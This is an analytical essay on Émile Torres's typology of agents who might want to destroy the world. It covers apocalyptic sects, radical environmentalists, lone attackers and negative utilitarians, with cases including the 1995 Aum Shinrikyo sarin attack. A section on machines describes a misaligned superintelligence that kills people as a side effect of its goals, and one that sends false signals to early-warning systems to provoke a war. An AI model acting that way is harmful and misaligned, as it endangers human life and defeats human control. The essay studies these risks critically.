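# Torres's typology of omnicidal agents: who would want to destroy the world

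## The question the paper asks, and the idea of agential risk

In 2018 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, published *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena* in the journal *Aggression and Violent Behavior*. The paper is a survey of real people who wanted to end humanity or wreck civilization. An omnicidal agent wants every human dead, while an anti-civilizational agent wants to destroy civilization but may be content for people to live on in some simpler way. In the abstract, Torres describes the people in the survey as having "a death wish for humanity or destruction wish for civilization", and names four kinds of belief or desire that should worry scholars: omnicidal, mass genocidal, anti-civilizational and apocalyptic.

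People who would want to destroy the world are rare, and none has succeeded, but Torres surveys them because new technologies are giving small groups and even individuals the power to do harm on a scale that once required an army. Someone who would once have written a manifesto or carried out a local massacre could therefore do much greater harm. Torres offers the survey as groundwork for later research and as a resource for counterterrorism experts.

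A survey of this kind can only find people who spoke up. The philosopher Simon Knutsson commented on a Torres paper that listed people with omnicidal urges, noting that the list leaves out anyone who has the same wish, or a morality that implies it, but keeps quiet.

### Tools and agents

The survey builds on the idea of agential risk, the part of existential risk that depends on who might cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Torres had developed this idea two years earlier, in several articles published in 2016.

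An existential risk is a possible event that would cause human extinction or permanently and severely reduce humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, calls the first kind an extinction risk and the second a stagnation risk. A stagnation risk would leave survivors in a permanent state of deprivation, which Torres compares to life in present-day North Korea or in the Paleolithic. The distinction matters because most of the people who would want one of these outcomes would not want the other.

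Torres is interested in the existential risks that come from people misusing dual-use technology. Other existential risks, such as asteroids, have no would-be destroyer behind them. Neither does climate change, which Torres treats as an accidental byproduct of industry. "Dual-use" once meant having both civilian and military uses, but it now covers any technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power plant can also enrich it for a bomb. The gene-editing technique CRISPR might help scientists cure diseases or help a terrorist make a pathogen. Many of these technologies are becoming more powerful and some are also becoming easier to get, so the number of people who could do great damage is growing.

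Torres's complaint was that scholars of existential risk had studied the tools that could destroy the world at length but had hardly studied who might use them. The literature mentioned "psychopaths", "hate groups" and "malevolent governments" in passing, usually without saying how these differ. Torres (2016), in the February essay *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, cites Bostrom's 2002 paper as the prime example, since it has several taxonomies of risks but none of agents. Torres allows one exception, superintelligent AI, which had received plenty of attention. It counts as an agent because Torres defines an agent as any entity able to choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. The complaint is fair only about existential risk studies, a small field, because scholars of religion and terrorism had been studying violent apocalyptic groups for years. Torres draws heavily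 on their work.

Torres wanted scholars to study the agent-tool coupling, the combination of an agent and a technology that can do the damage. Destroying the world takes both a powerful enough weapon and someone willing to use it. IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal, announced the August article with an analogy. If a stranger points a gun at your head, you would want to know about the gun, but also about the stranger's motives and what might set them off.

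Torres's main argument for this is a thought experiment about two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out a species, and its dominant species is peaceable, compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has one such technology and a species of warmongers. Given the inhabitants, we should expect Y to destroy itself first, even though a count of weapons alone would make it look safer. In *Who would destroy the world?*, a short December piece for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with the same main title as the later paper, Torres (2016) adds unequal access. The psychopaths' world is still the worse place to live, even though only a quarter of them can reach its single weapon, while virtually every citizen of the peaceful world can reach a world-ending weapon.

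This thought experiment shows that counting weapons is not enough to estimate risk. It is much weaker evidence of how much agents matter in the actual world, whose population is neither all peaceniks nor all psychopaths, and where the risk depends on a few unusual people among billions of ordinary ones. It also applies only to intentional harm. Torres writes that world X appears "extremely safe" given its inhabitants, but grants a paragraph later that they might well destroy themselves by accident.

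### Terror and error

Torres distinguishes catastrophes by intention alone, using "terror" for those that someone causes on purpose and "error" for those that someone causes by accident. The terms come from the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Torres credits in *Error and Terror*, an essay on which of the two is the greater danger.

Torres suspects that error is a greater danger than deliberate destruction, because anyone with access to the means could destroy the world by mistake, including those who might do it on purpose. In Torres's example, nobody wants to destroy the world, but 500 of its ten billion people have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake for a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so doom within ten years is about 99 percent likely.

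The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the slips are independent and that nobody adds a safety catch after the first near miss. But the same arithmetic shows why very rare people could matter once many people have access to a button. The 2018 survey's argument depends on this point. Suppose one person in a million would press the button deliberately. If 500 people chosen at random get buttons, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 0.05 percent. If ten million people get buttons, it is above 99.99 percent.

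A remedy for terror may therefore do nothing about error. In the December article, Torres discusses "moral bioenhancement", the proposal to use drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic and fair. This could bring our world closer to the peaceful one in the thought experiment, but Torres concedes that good character seems unconnected to avoiding accidents.

### Who would press the button

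To identify the people who would destroy the world on purpose, Torres imagines a future in which every citizen can reach a doomsday button, and asks who would push it. This doomsday button test removes cost, skill and the risk of arrest as factors, so the answer depends only on who wants to destroy the world.

In the August article, Torres sets two conditions for an agent who means to cause extinction. The agent must be suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on surviving the catastrophe, and must want every other human being to die. Torres uses "omnicidal" there in a narrow sense, for the second condition alone, and reserves "true omnicide" for cases where both hold.

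These conditions rule out the vast majority of candidates. In *Error and Terror*, Torres cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of terrorists in the world, and adds that if 4 percent of people are sociopaths, there are some 296 million of them. These figures may be a fair count of people who might do something terrible, but they are useless as a count of people who would cause human extinction if they could. Political terrorists, including nationalists, separatists, Marxists and even most anarchists, want a population to live under better arrangements once the struggle is over. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland for the Irish people. A group like this would defeat its own purpose by causing human extinction, because the people it wanted to help would be dead.

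States fail the test for much the same reason. North Korea's leaders may dream of ruling the world, Torres writes, and might even come to think that launching missiles at the West would help. But an all-out nuclear exchange could bring on a nuclear winter, in which crops would fail around the globe and the regime would be unable to hold the territory it wanted. Torres notes that this assumes the regime is rational. It also assumes that the regime understands nuclear winter, which it may not.

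Suicide bombers are willing to die, but Torres replies that they die so that their group can live. The February essay calls this concern "post-conflict group preservation", and in a LessWrong comment, posting as philosophytorres, Torres suggests that where people fight to the death for their group, the group is the relevant unit. That seems right, though it changes where each of the two conditions matters. An individual suicide bomber accepts death, and so meets the demand to be suicidal, but doesn't wish for everyone else to die. Among individuals, then, that wish mostly determines who counts as omnicidal. The demand to be suicidal matters mainly for states and movements, which can send any number of members to their deaths and still intend to survive.

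The Islamic State is hard to classify. In the December article, it is an example of terrorists who would not want to destroy the world, because they want Muslim control of the Middle East. In the February and August articles, it is an example of an apocalyptic movement that sees itself as helping to bring about the end of the world. Both descriptions may be accurate, either of different members or of the same members at different times. The test depends on what an agent wants most, which is unclear for a group that wants both a state and an apocalypse.

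An agent who fails the test can still be dangerous. In the February essay, Torres separates existential catastrophes from global ones that kill huge numbers of people but leave humanity able to recover, and expects far more agents to be willing to cause the recoverable kind. Torres later calls what those agents would press a "catastrophe button". But nobody knows exactly how severe a catastrophe can be before humanity can no longer recover. A state that hopes to win a nuclear war has to guess how many missiles will defeat its rivals without starting a nuclear winter that kills everyone. If it guesses too high, an attack it meant to be limited causes an existential catastrophe by mistake.

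### Crippling civilization, and sparing a few

The conditions are much looser when the aim is stagnation. The agent may be suicidal, or may want everyone else dead, or neither, but not both. Someone could try to disable industrial civilization for good without hurting themselves or anyone else, in a suicide attack, or by killing other people and staying alive. Torres requires only an ideology incompatible with humanity's reaching a "posthuman" state, in which technology has raised human capacities beyond their natural limits. This includes people who merely want the world to live under one religious law forever. Whether they belong in the same category as people who want to kill everyone depends on how much one cares about the posthuman state.

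Some people want nearly all of humanity gone. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own members to survive a world war that would destroy almost everyone else. James Ellison, who led a far-right American militia, believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war between white Europeans and everybody else. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay that summarizes Torres's work, says it is easy to imagine Ellison's group pressing an "end of the world" button, and adds in a footnote that the person pressing it would have to be white.

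Under the strict conditions neither counts as omnicidal, because a button that killed everyone would also kill Aum's members and the white side in Ellison's war. Torres accepts this in the August article, remarking that no notable group has ever combined suicide with omnicide, though the article also places Aum among movements that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". The stricter usage is better, because the wish for survivors changes what an agent will do. People who intend to survive need a shelter, a vaccine or a weapon that spares them, and they have reason to refuse anything they might not be able to control. The 2018 abstract lists "mass genocidal" wishes separately from omnicidal ones, and that category seems to fit such people better.

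An attack meant to leave survivors could still end humanity. In *Error and Terror*, Torres raises the case of a pathogen meant to kill only the unvaccinated, which could kill the vaccinated too. The survivors might also be too few to keep the species going. In the extreme case, someone wants to kill everyone else and live on alone. By Torres's definitions this person is omnicidal but not suicidal, so the plan falls under stagnation, even though humanity would end when the survivor died.

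The two conditions also leave out some people who would cause human extinction, because they describe someone who wants to kill everyone, and extinction doesn't strictly require killing. In the August article Torres imagines a button that sterilizes every human being, and rightly counts the result as extinction. A person could press that button while hoping to live to ninety and wishing nobody dead. Killing everyone isn't always an existential catastrophe either, if the term means that intelligent life from Earth disappears or never fulfils its potential. Knutsson's example is a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being and kills all of us to fill space with happier beings. If the definition mentions human extinction, this would still be an existential catastrophe.

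### From 2016 to 2018

The February 2016 essay listed four kinds of agent, and the August article listed five. A textbook followed in 2017. In a review of it, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, Umbrello (2018) singles out the agent-tool coupling and the large share of the book devoted to agents. Two papers came out in 2018. According to *Who shapes global risk*, the one in the journal *Futures* contains the framework and the button test, while *Who would destroy the world?* provides real examples of such agents. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) dates the whole approach to 2018, though most of its parts were in print by the end of 2016. Torres also adds a second way of sorting the agents, by what they aim to bring about.

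## The types of agent and the cases behind them

Torres explains in the 2023 chapter that earlier work on agential risk sorted dangerous agents by who they are and what drives them. The types changed over time, and the two 2018 papers include six in total.

| Kind of agent | August 2016 | December 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Religious terrorists | Apocalyptic terrorists | Apocalyptic terrorists |
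| Environmental | Ecoterrorists | Future ecoterrorists | Radical ecoterrorists |
| Personal | Idiosyncratic actors | Idiosyncratic agents | Idiosyncratic actors |
| Moral | None | Negative utilitarians | Misguided moral actors |
| Machine | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Misaligned superintelligence |
| State | Rogue states | Unlikely | None |
| Alien | None | None | Belligerent extraterrestrials |

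Torres included rogue states on the August list because of the risk of stagnation, arguing that if North Korea somehow became a world government, it would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. But states fail the doomsday button test, so they fit badly in a survey of people who want humanity dead. The religious category also narrowed. In August it included al-Qaeda, which wants Islamic law everywhere, and "dominionist" Christians in the United States, who believe God commands them to govern by biblical law. By December it covered only apocalyptic believers.

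### Apocalyptic believers

Most terrorists want supporters, so they have to worry about disgusting them. Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, terrorism writers whom Torres quotes, argue that apocalyptic groups lack this restraint because they think they are fighting the ultimate battle. This thinking can easily lead to mass killing if the faithful believe that God will remake the world after a final war and that they can start that war. They see the people it would kill as God's enemies, or believe those people will go on to an afterlife that matters more than this life.

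James Ellison's militia, called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, started as a fairly ordinary Christian fundamentalist group in the United States. Ellison turned it into an armed anti-government terrorist organization. He believed that starting the race war he expected would bring Christ back sooner. He would presumably have pressed a button that started the war, but not one that also killed his own side.

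Other apocalyptic groups have sought only their own deaths. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American UFO religion, killed themselves because they believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet would collect them. Torres also classes the deaths in a Ugandan group, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, as a mass suicide. This is odd, because Torres writes that the movement "slaughtered" 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless. Leaders who kill their own followers are closer to Torres's missing case, a sect that wants everyone dead including itself, than people who choose to die are.

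Torres expects more such movements, partly because so many people believe the end is near. In a 2010 Pew poll, 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. This is weak evidence about would-be destroyers, because nearly all of those people are waiting for God to act, and most would be horrified by someone who tried to hasten the end.

### Radical environmentalists

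Torres imagines that the American cockroach had halved the world's population of wild vertebrates in forty years and started a mass extinction. In that case, Torres argues, we would exterminate the cockroach. Torres then points out that the decline is real and that humans are to blame.

The argument only works for someone who accepts biocentrism, the view that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature. Even someone who accepts it need not conclude that killing people is justified. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, agrees that the biosphere would be better off without us, but it rejects violence and coercion and instead asks people to stop having children. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Its members should therefore refuse to press the doomsday button, or one that would sterilize everyone without their consent.

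The Gaia Liberation Front also wants humanity to go extinct. It doesn't object to voluntary extinction, but thinks that even a worldwide end to births would be too slow to save the planet. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the group calls humanity a "cancer" on the biosphere and urges a lone individual or small band to wipe out humans with engineered pathogens. The group favors disease because it could spare other species, while a nuclear war would not. If the group means what it says, it passes the button test more clearly than anyone else in the environmental category.

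It is hard to know how literally to take the Front. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* describes it as "amorphous" and places it alongside the Church of Euthanasia, an anti-natalist organization whose protests imitate Dada's absurdity. In 1994 the Church published the Front's statement of purpose under the subtitle "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children. Even if the statement is a joke, a reader could still take it seriously.

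On September 1, 2010, James Lee took three people hostage at gunpoint in the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Silver Spring, Maryland. Police shot him dead after several hours, and the hostages escaped unharmed. According to The Washington Times (2010), his 11-point manifesto called humans "the most destructive, filthy, pollutive creatures around" and demanded different programmes from the network. He also wanted people to stop having babies, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilized every human being.

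That seems right, but it is little evidence of whether Lee would have killed everyone. Someone who wants births to stop might be willing to press the sterilizing button but not the lethal one. Lee's main demand was for educational television, which would need living viewers. His motives are also uncertain. Bron Taylor, a scholar of religion, wrote in The Immanent Frame the week after the shooting that personal troubles, isolation and mental illness were possible factors, and warned that we may never know.

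Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", mailed bombs to people he associated with modern technology. He wanted to destroy what he called "the economic and technological basis of the present society", but he had no wish for human extinction. Torres therefore imagines another button for him, one that would bring civilization down, and thinks he would probably have pressed it, accepting that people might die as a result. This understates the harm, because billions of people depend on industrial farming and medicine, and a sudden collapse would kill a great many of them whatever Kaczynski hoped. Still, his aim would have affected his choice of weapon. In the December article, Torres suggests that an eco-anarchist like Kaczynski would avoid self-replicating nanobots that eat the environment, since he wants to preserve the wilderness.

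Someone who says they would press a doomsday button may be willing to kill everyone, sterilize everyone or end industrial society, so anyone counting dangerous people needs to specify which of these they mean.

### People with private grievances

Idiosyncratic actors have no shared ideology, and anyone with a bad enough grudge could be one. Torres thinks this is arguably the category with the most potential members.

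In 1999 Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. They had hoped for an attack on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing. If their propane bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died. Torres concludes that if the two had hated the whole world, not only their schoolmates, and had had a doomsday button, they would have pushed it. Torres's reason is that their deeper motive was apparently revenge on bullies, and there could be no better way to show everyone their power.

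This argument is weak. Revenge of that kind requires survivors who know they have lost, and pressing the button would leave none. The conclusion that Harris and Klebold would press it also depends on first assuming that they hated humanity.

But there are better grounds than this argument for including Harris. He wrote in his diaries that he wanted to see the world burn and to kill mankind. He went on to murder people and die in the attempt, so his words deserve more weight than what most angry teenagers write. If anyone in the survey would have pressed the lethal button, he is a good candidate. These diaries are evidence only about Harris, so the case for including Klebold needs separate evidence.

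Torres uses Marvin Heemeyer as a model of someone who might wreck civilization without meaning to kill anyone. Heemeyer, a welder with a muffler repair shop in Colorado, had spent years fighting the town over zoning. On June 4, 2004, he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another for more than two hours. About 200 rounds of ammunition failed to stop him. When the machine got stuck in a basement, he shot himself. Nobody else died.

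Residents who sympathized with Heemeyer claimed that he tried to avoid hurting people, but this is hard to reconcile with the three gun-ports he built into the bulldozer. More importantly, his grievance was against one town. Torres asks what a future Heemeyer might do with a grudge against civilization. It is reasonable to worry about such a person, but the real Heemeyer never held that grudge, so on the evidence he does not qualify as an omnicidal agent. He also believed that God had given him the task of attacking the town, which blurs the line between idiosyncratic and religious agents.

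These people are hard to find in advance because they share no ideology. An apocalyptic sect may be exposed by its sermons or by members who talk. Torres hopes that psychology, surveillance or future "brain-decoder technologies" will identify the dangerous individuals. That would mean watching enormous numbers of people with grudges, almost none of whom will ever hurt anyone.

### Moral doctrines

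Negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering, and in its strong form nothing else counts. In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart raised an objection to the theory. As Torres recounts it, people who do not exist cannot suffer, so the most ethical person would be a "world-exploder". This person would destroy the world out of benevolence.

Strong negative utilitarianism favours destroying the world whenever doing so would cause less suffering than would occur if life went on. A painless weapon would cause almost no suffering, and a long future would contain an enormous amount, so even a horrible extermination could qualify. Happiness doesn't count in this comparison, so no amount of it can change the result. Weaker versions let enough happiness outweigh some suffering, so they can avoid the conclusion, but only if the future is good enough.

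A button that kills only humans might not satisfy the theory. Other animals suffer too, and intelligent beings might one day be able to help them, so human extinction could leave more suffering in the world than human survival would. The nineteenth-century German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann saw a version of this problem. As Torres describes his view, we should keep developing science and civilization until we discover how to end all life in the universe, so he would presumably not have pressed a button that killed only humans.

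Torres calls people who think an empty world would be better pro-extinctionists, and finds that almost none of them advocate omnicide. David Benatar, the best known, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, brought about by people choosing not to have children. Philipp Mainländer, a German pessimist, recommended universal childlessness and, for some, suicide. Torres also counts Simon Knutsson as a pro-extinctionist, though Knutsson has written that an empty world is the best possible one but would not call it good.

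A person's judgement about which world is best gives them a reason to kill everyone only if they also think that bringing about that world overrides other people's rights. Strong negative utilitarians think this if they follow their theory, but Benatar does not.

Knutsson complained that Torres singles out negative utilitarianism. He was commenting on Torres's LessWrong post *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, which linked to three papers without giving their titles. His complaint was about the second, which Torres described as "a comprehensive list of actual humans" with omnicidal urges. That description fits *Who would destroy the world?*. Another comment refers to gene-editing research from 2017 as a few months old, which suggests that the thread dates from 2017 or early 2018. Knutsson was therefore probably responding to a draft of that 2018 survey, but the evidence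 in the thread is not conclusive.

The paper Knutsson read conceded in a footnote that classical utilitarianism, "taken to its extreme", might also create an existential risk, and cited the philosopher David Pearce for the argument. Knutsson welcomed the footnote, but pointed out that Pearce's argument was about what the theory implies, and that no classical utilitarian was reporting an urge to kill. If a typology classifies people by what their moral theories imply, it has to do so for every moral theory. Knutsson suggested that Torres first check whether Torres's own morality implies killing everyone, and guessed that someone could make a case that it does.

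Another commenter wrote that a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would want to convert the world into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, which would kill us all. A utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences might rewire our brains until they were no longer ours. Someone replied that destroying the world is far easier than making orgasmium, because diverting an asteroid or engineering a plague might be possible soon, while orgasmium is a long way off.

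A strong negative utilitarian should press a button that destroys the world if doing so ends all suffering. A classical utilitarian who expects a happy future should not press it, because that happiness would be lost, but should press a button that also replaces us with happier beings. Both views can therefore require destroying humanity, which Torres's 2018 heading, "misguided moral actors", obscures. The heading in effect means people who reject the long-term transhumanist conclusions of classical utilitarianism, so Torres treats the extreme implications of negative utilitarianism as an error and those of classical utilitarianism as the standard.

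### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring others. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that not existing is best. The FBI gave a similar account, according to ASIS International. Bartkus argued in his writings that procreation only exposes more people to suffering and death.

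Bartkus seems to have chosen the clinic for what it represented. In a recording quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), a speaker who appears to be Bartkus calls himself "anti-life" and describes in vitro fertilization as "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology". The Justice Department says the blast destroyed the clinic's building, but Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports that the embryos inside survived. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who they said shared Bartkus's beliefs, with supplying chemicals for the bomb. Park died in custody weeks later, before he could be tried.

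The bombing shows that someone can move from thinking life is bad to attacking people over it, which makes the moral category seem less hypothetical than it did in 2018. It is harder to say whether Bartkus would have pressed the doomsday button. Anti-natalism alone gives no reason to, as Benatar's position shows. Pro-mortalism might, if "non-existence is best" applies to people who are already alive and want to live. Even his willingness to die is uncertain. The Justice Department calls the attack a suicide bombing, while OPB reported that investigators had not said whether he meant to kill himself. He is probably a plausible yes, but a weaker one than Harris, who wrote about mankind.

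### Machines that kill as a side effect

Superintelligent AI comes first on both of the earliest lists. In February 2016, Torres imagined that it might destroy us out of enmity, as we destroy cockroaches, or might be indifferent to us. The August article explains how indifference could kill. It defines intelligence as the ability to get what one wants, and a very capable machine could want almost anything. If it wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, it might kill us to use the atoms in our bodies as raw material. Even an AI given the kinder goal of eliminating human sadness might, by the same reasoning as Smart's argument, kill everyone, because sadness requires humans.

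Torres counts a machine like the paperclip-maker as an agent, but that doesn't mean it wants to destroy the world. If it could get all the atoms it needed elsewhere just as easily, it would have no reason to kill anyone. The Gaia Liberation Front would still want us dead, because it objects to our existence. Ellison is harder to classify, since he wanted mass death as a means to something else, but on his theology there was no other way to get it.

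The indifferent machine therefore belongs on a list of things that might destroy the world, but not on a list of those who want to. A hostile one belongs on both, as do any humans who build it to be hostile. Torres makes this last point in August, classing such programmers as agential risks even though the machine would do the killing. Putting an indifferent AI next to Harris also suggests the wrong remedy, because the AI has no hatred that anyone could talk it out of. The useful work is getting its goals right before anyone switches it on.

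In the August article, Torres agreed with the experts who called superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival, but by 2025 Torres was "quite skeptical" of the arguments for AI doom and used the scenario only to ask what would be bad about extinction. The extraterrestrials Torres included in 2018 are belligerent by definition, and no one has ever encountered any.

### Turchin's superpowers

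Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, responded to the August list with *The map of agents which may create x-risks*. He wanted to add superpowers, which he says created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they were leading the race to build general AI. He also added agents who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail, possibly in a good cause. His last addition was the community that works on preventing existential risks, which could fail to stop an obvious danger or give terrorists ideas.

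Adding superpowers, which do not want to end the world, changes the question from who would like to do it to who might. Turchin's colour scheme partly preserves this distinction. Red marks agents who already exist and have the means, such as superpowers. Yellow marks those who exist and have the will but lack the technology, green marks those whose values are possible but whom nobody has yet met, and blue marks those who become dangerous only after new technologies arrive, such as children with biology kits. Placing the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in the yellow group alongside the Islamic State is plainly a mistake, because the movement wants humans to go extinct but is unwilling to force them to.

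Turchin also argues that once dangerous technology is everywhere, only the number of people who have it will matter, not their exact motives. This is too strong, but arithmetic partly supports it. If ten million people have doomsday buttons and one person in a million would press, about ten people would do so. Even if a programme based on a perfect understanding of every type of agent stopped nine out of ten would-be pressers, one would remain on average, and the chance that at least one owner presses would still be about 63 percent.

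## Stated aims, sincere intent and false alarms

In the 2023 chapter, Torres sorts dangerous agents by their aims as well as their motives. The four aims are killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres calls these "largely orthogonal" to motives, which means that someone's motive is a poor guide to their aim. An agent can have several aims at once, though Torres thinks many have only one as their ultimate goal.

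### One motive, several aims

The environmental cases show the difference best. The Gaia Liberation Front and Ted Kaczynski both objected to what modern humanity was doing to nature, but the Front wants humans to go extinct, while Kaczynski wanted only to get rid of industry. Calling both "ecoterrorists" hides their different aims, which are the most useful information for stopping them. A laboratory that handles pathogens has reason to worry about someone with the Front's aim, while a power company has reason to worry about someone with Kaczynski's.

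Similar private grievances can also lead to different kinds of violence. In the August 2016 article, Torres traces both the Columbine massacre and Marvin Heemeyer's bulldozer rampage to bullying, real or perceived. Harris and Klebold tried to kill as many people as they could, while Heemeyer knocked down buildings.

People can also share an aim but have different motives. The Front wants extinction for the sake of the biosphere, a strong negative utilitarian might want it in order to end suffering, and Harris wrote about it out of hatred. Keeping dangerous pathogens locked up would work against all of them, but talking them out of it would take a different argument for each.

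The third aim, starting a war, is the most useful addition. Several states already own doomsday weapons, so someone who wants a world war need only trick or provoke one of those states into using them. In the August article, Torres imagines a superintelligent machine doing this by sending false signals to early-warning systems, but a human group could have the same idea.

The two ways of sorting are not fully independent, though. A strong negative utilitarian has little reason to destroy civilization and leave the survivors hungry. An apocalyptic war is also rarely anyone's ultimate goal. James Ellison, for example, wanted a race war as a means of bringing Christ back.

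### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case to classify, and the most important, because its members used a chemical weapon. On the morning of March 20, 1995, five of them, including physics graduates and a former heart surgeon, boarded Tokyo subway trains with plastic sacks of liquid sarin hidden in newspaper. Each put his parcel on the floor, punctured it with a sharpened umbrella tip and got off. The trains were all heading for Kasumigaseki, the station beneath the government district. In *Terror in the Mind of God* (2000), Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, counts twelve dead and more than 5,500 people affected.

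Torres discussed the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, at the Stanford conference that produced the 2023 chapter. Paul Edwards, one of the Stanford scholars involved, summarizes the talk in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*. He writes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao never sought to end all human life but that others, including Asahara, have. He then contradicts this by saying that Asahara hoped to provoke a nuclear Armageddon that "only a few faithful would survive". If the second statement is right, Asahara had the third of the four aims, and the deaths of most of humanity would have been a consequence he accepted or welcomed.

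The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives a similar account of Asahara. According to it, he believed that Aum would set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and that he would emerge from it as a new Jesus Christ. In this account, that belief was why Aum pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Juergensmeyer heard a different account when he went to Tokyo less than a year after the attack. His best witness was a former Aum member whom he calls Takeshi Nakamura. Asahara had taught that a third world war would come in 1997, and that evil forces would attack with radiation, poison gas and disease. Only people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive, and they would build a better world. Nakamura longed to be one of them. When he heard about the gas attack, he assumed that the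 war had begun. He and his colleagues suspected that America had secretly taken control of the Japanese government, which had then gassed its own people.

So Nakamura had joined a group he thought would shelter him from a catastrophe, and he had no idea that its leaders were trying to cause one. This is good evidence of what a recruit believed but much weaker evidence of what Asahara intended, because Nakamura had joined only two months before the attack and finished his initiation less than two weeks before it. Juergensmeyer also spoke to two officials at the Tokyo headquarters and to volunteers in Aum's bookstore, but Asahara was in custody. When asked whether Asahara had planned the attack, one of the officials said he didn't know, but that if Asahara had, there must have been "a religious reason".

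By the time of the interview, Nakamura had concluded that Asahara was guilty, and he offered three explanations: that Asahara wanted to control Japan and "be like a king", that he felt trapped by police investigations and wanted to go out "with a bang", and that he wanted people to see him as a saviour whose prophecies came true. The idea that Aum meant to rule comes from the first explanation, which is a guess by one former member who barely knew Asahara.

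Aum diluted the sarin for the attack to about 30 percent strength, which Juergensmeyer says was solely to protect the five members carrying it. At 70 or 80 percent, it would have killed thousands. A group that weakens its weapon to protect its own members is not trying to kill everyone, including itself. The choice of target also fits a group lashing out at the authorities better than one trying to start a nuclear war. But Asahara could have had a local reason for this attack and still hoped for the larger war, and trouble with the Tokyo police doesn't easily explain why Aum sought nuclear weapons.

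Nakamura's third explanation is the most worrying, because a prophet whose standing depends on his predictions has a reason to make them come true. A group that merely expects Armageddon can therefore end up causing it. Asahara also removed the usual moral objection to killing by teaching that it could be a favour to people caught up in an evil society, because an early death would spare them further bad karma and lift their souls. The teaching sets no limit on the number of victims. He said the idea was Tibetan, but the specialists Juergensmeyer consulted doubt that any authentic Tibetan text contains it. Aum kept it in a textbook for advanced members, so someone like Nakamura might never have seen it.

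Aum told the public something different again. In a book published a few months before the attack, Asahara predicted that someone would use sarin on the population and urged people to join movements like his for protection. A search for people with an unusual interest in sarin would have worked better than a search for declared wishes to kill, which would have found him warning about a gas attack.

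### The trouble with "apocalyptic"

After 1995, Aum became the model of a dangerous sect. In *Spectres and shadows* (2002), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, examines intelligence reports that used Aum as a "textbook case" of millennial violence. One was the FBI's Project Megiddo, on what religious groups might do around the year 2000. Relying on one vivid model is a problem because many harmless groups share its most visible feature, a belief that the end is near.

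Justin Meggitt (2020), in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, argues that there are good grounds for dropping the label "apocalyptic terrorism". Since that is unlikely, he wants scholars to define it more narrowly and use it more cautiously. In a companion piece, *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, he shows that scholars use the label in several senses. Some mean only that an attack is catastrophic. Others mean that the attackers also hope to bring about a new world, or that their ideas descend from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation.

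Meggitt coins the term "pale horse syndrome", after a verse in Revelation, for the habit of seeing an existential threat where there is none. One of his examples concerns the manifesto of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right mass murderer. The manifesto quotes Revelation only once in 1,518 pages, as often as it quotes Tennyson's poems, but another scholar took that quotation, which is of the same verse, as proof that Revelation still inspires hatred of Muslims. Meggitt also points to the Jehovah's Witnesses, a stable and rather conservative movement that has kept apocalyptic ideas at its centre throughout its history. One of his students told the class that the world would end in the student's lifetime, as the student's father and grandfather had each expected in theirs.

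The label can lead people to miss real threats as well as raise false alarms. Meggitt cites research finding that apocalyptic groups are often most violent when belief is fading and members are starting to leave. This fits the Ugandan movement that Torres discusses, whose leaders killed their followers after a prophecy failed. Police who judged danger by the fervour of a group's sermons might therefore underestimate the group when it is most dangerous.

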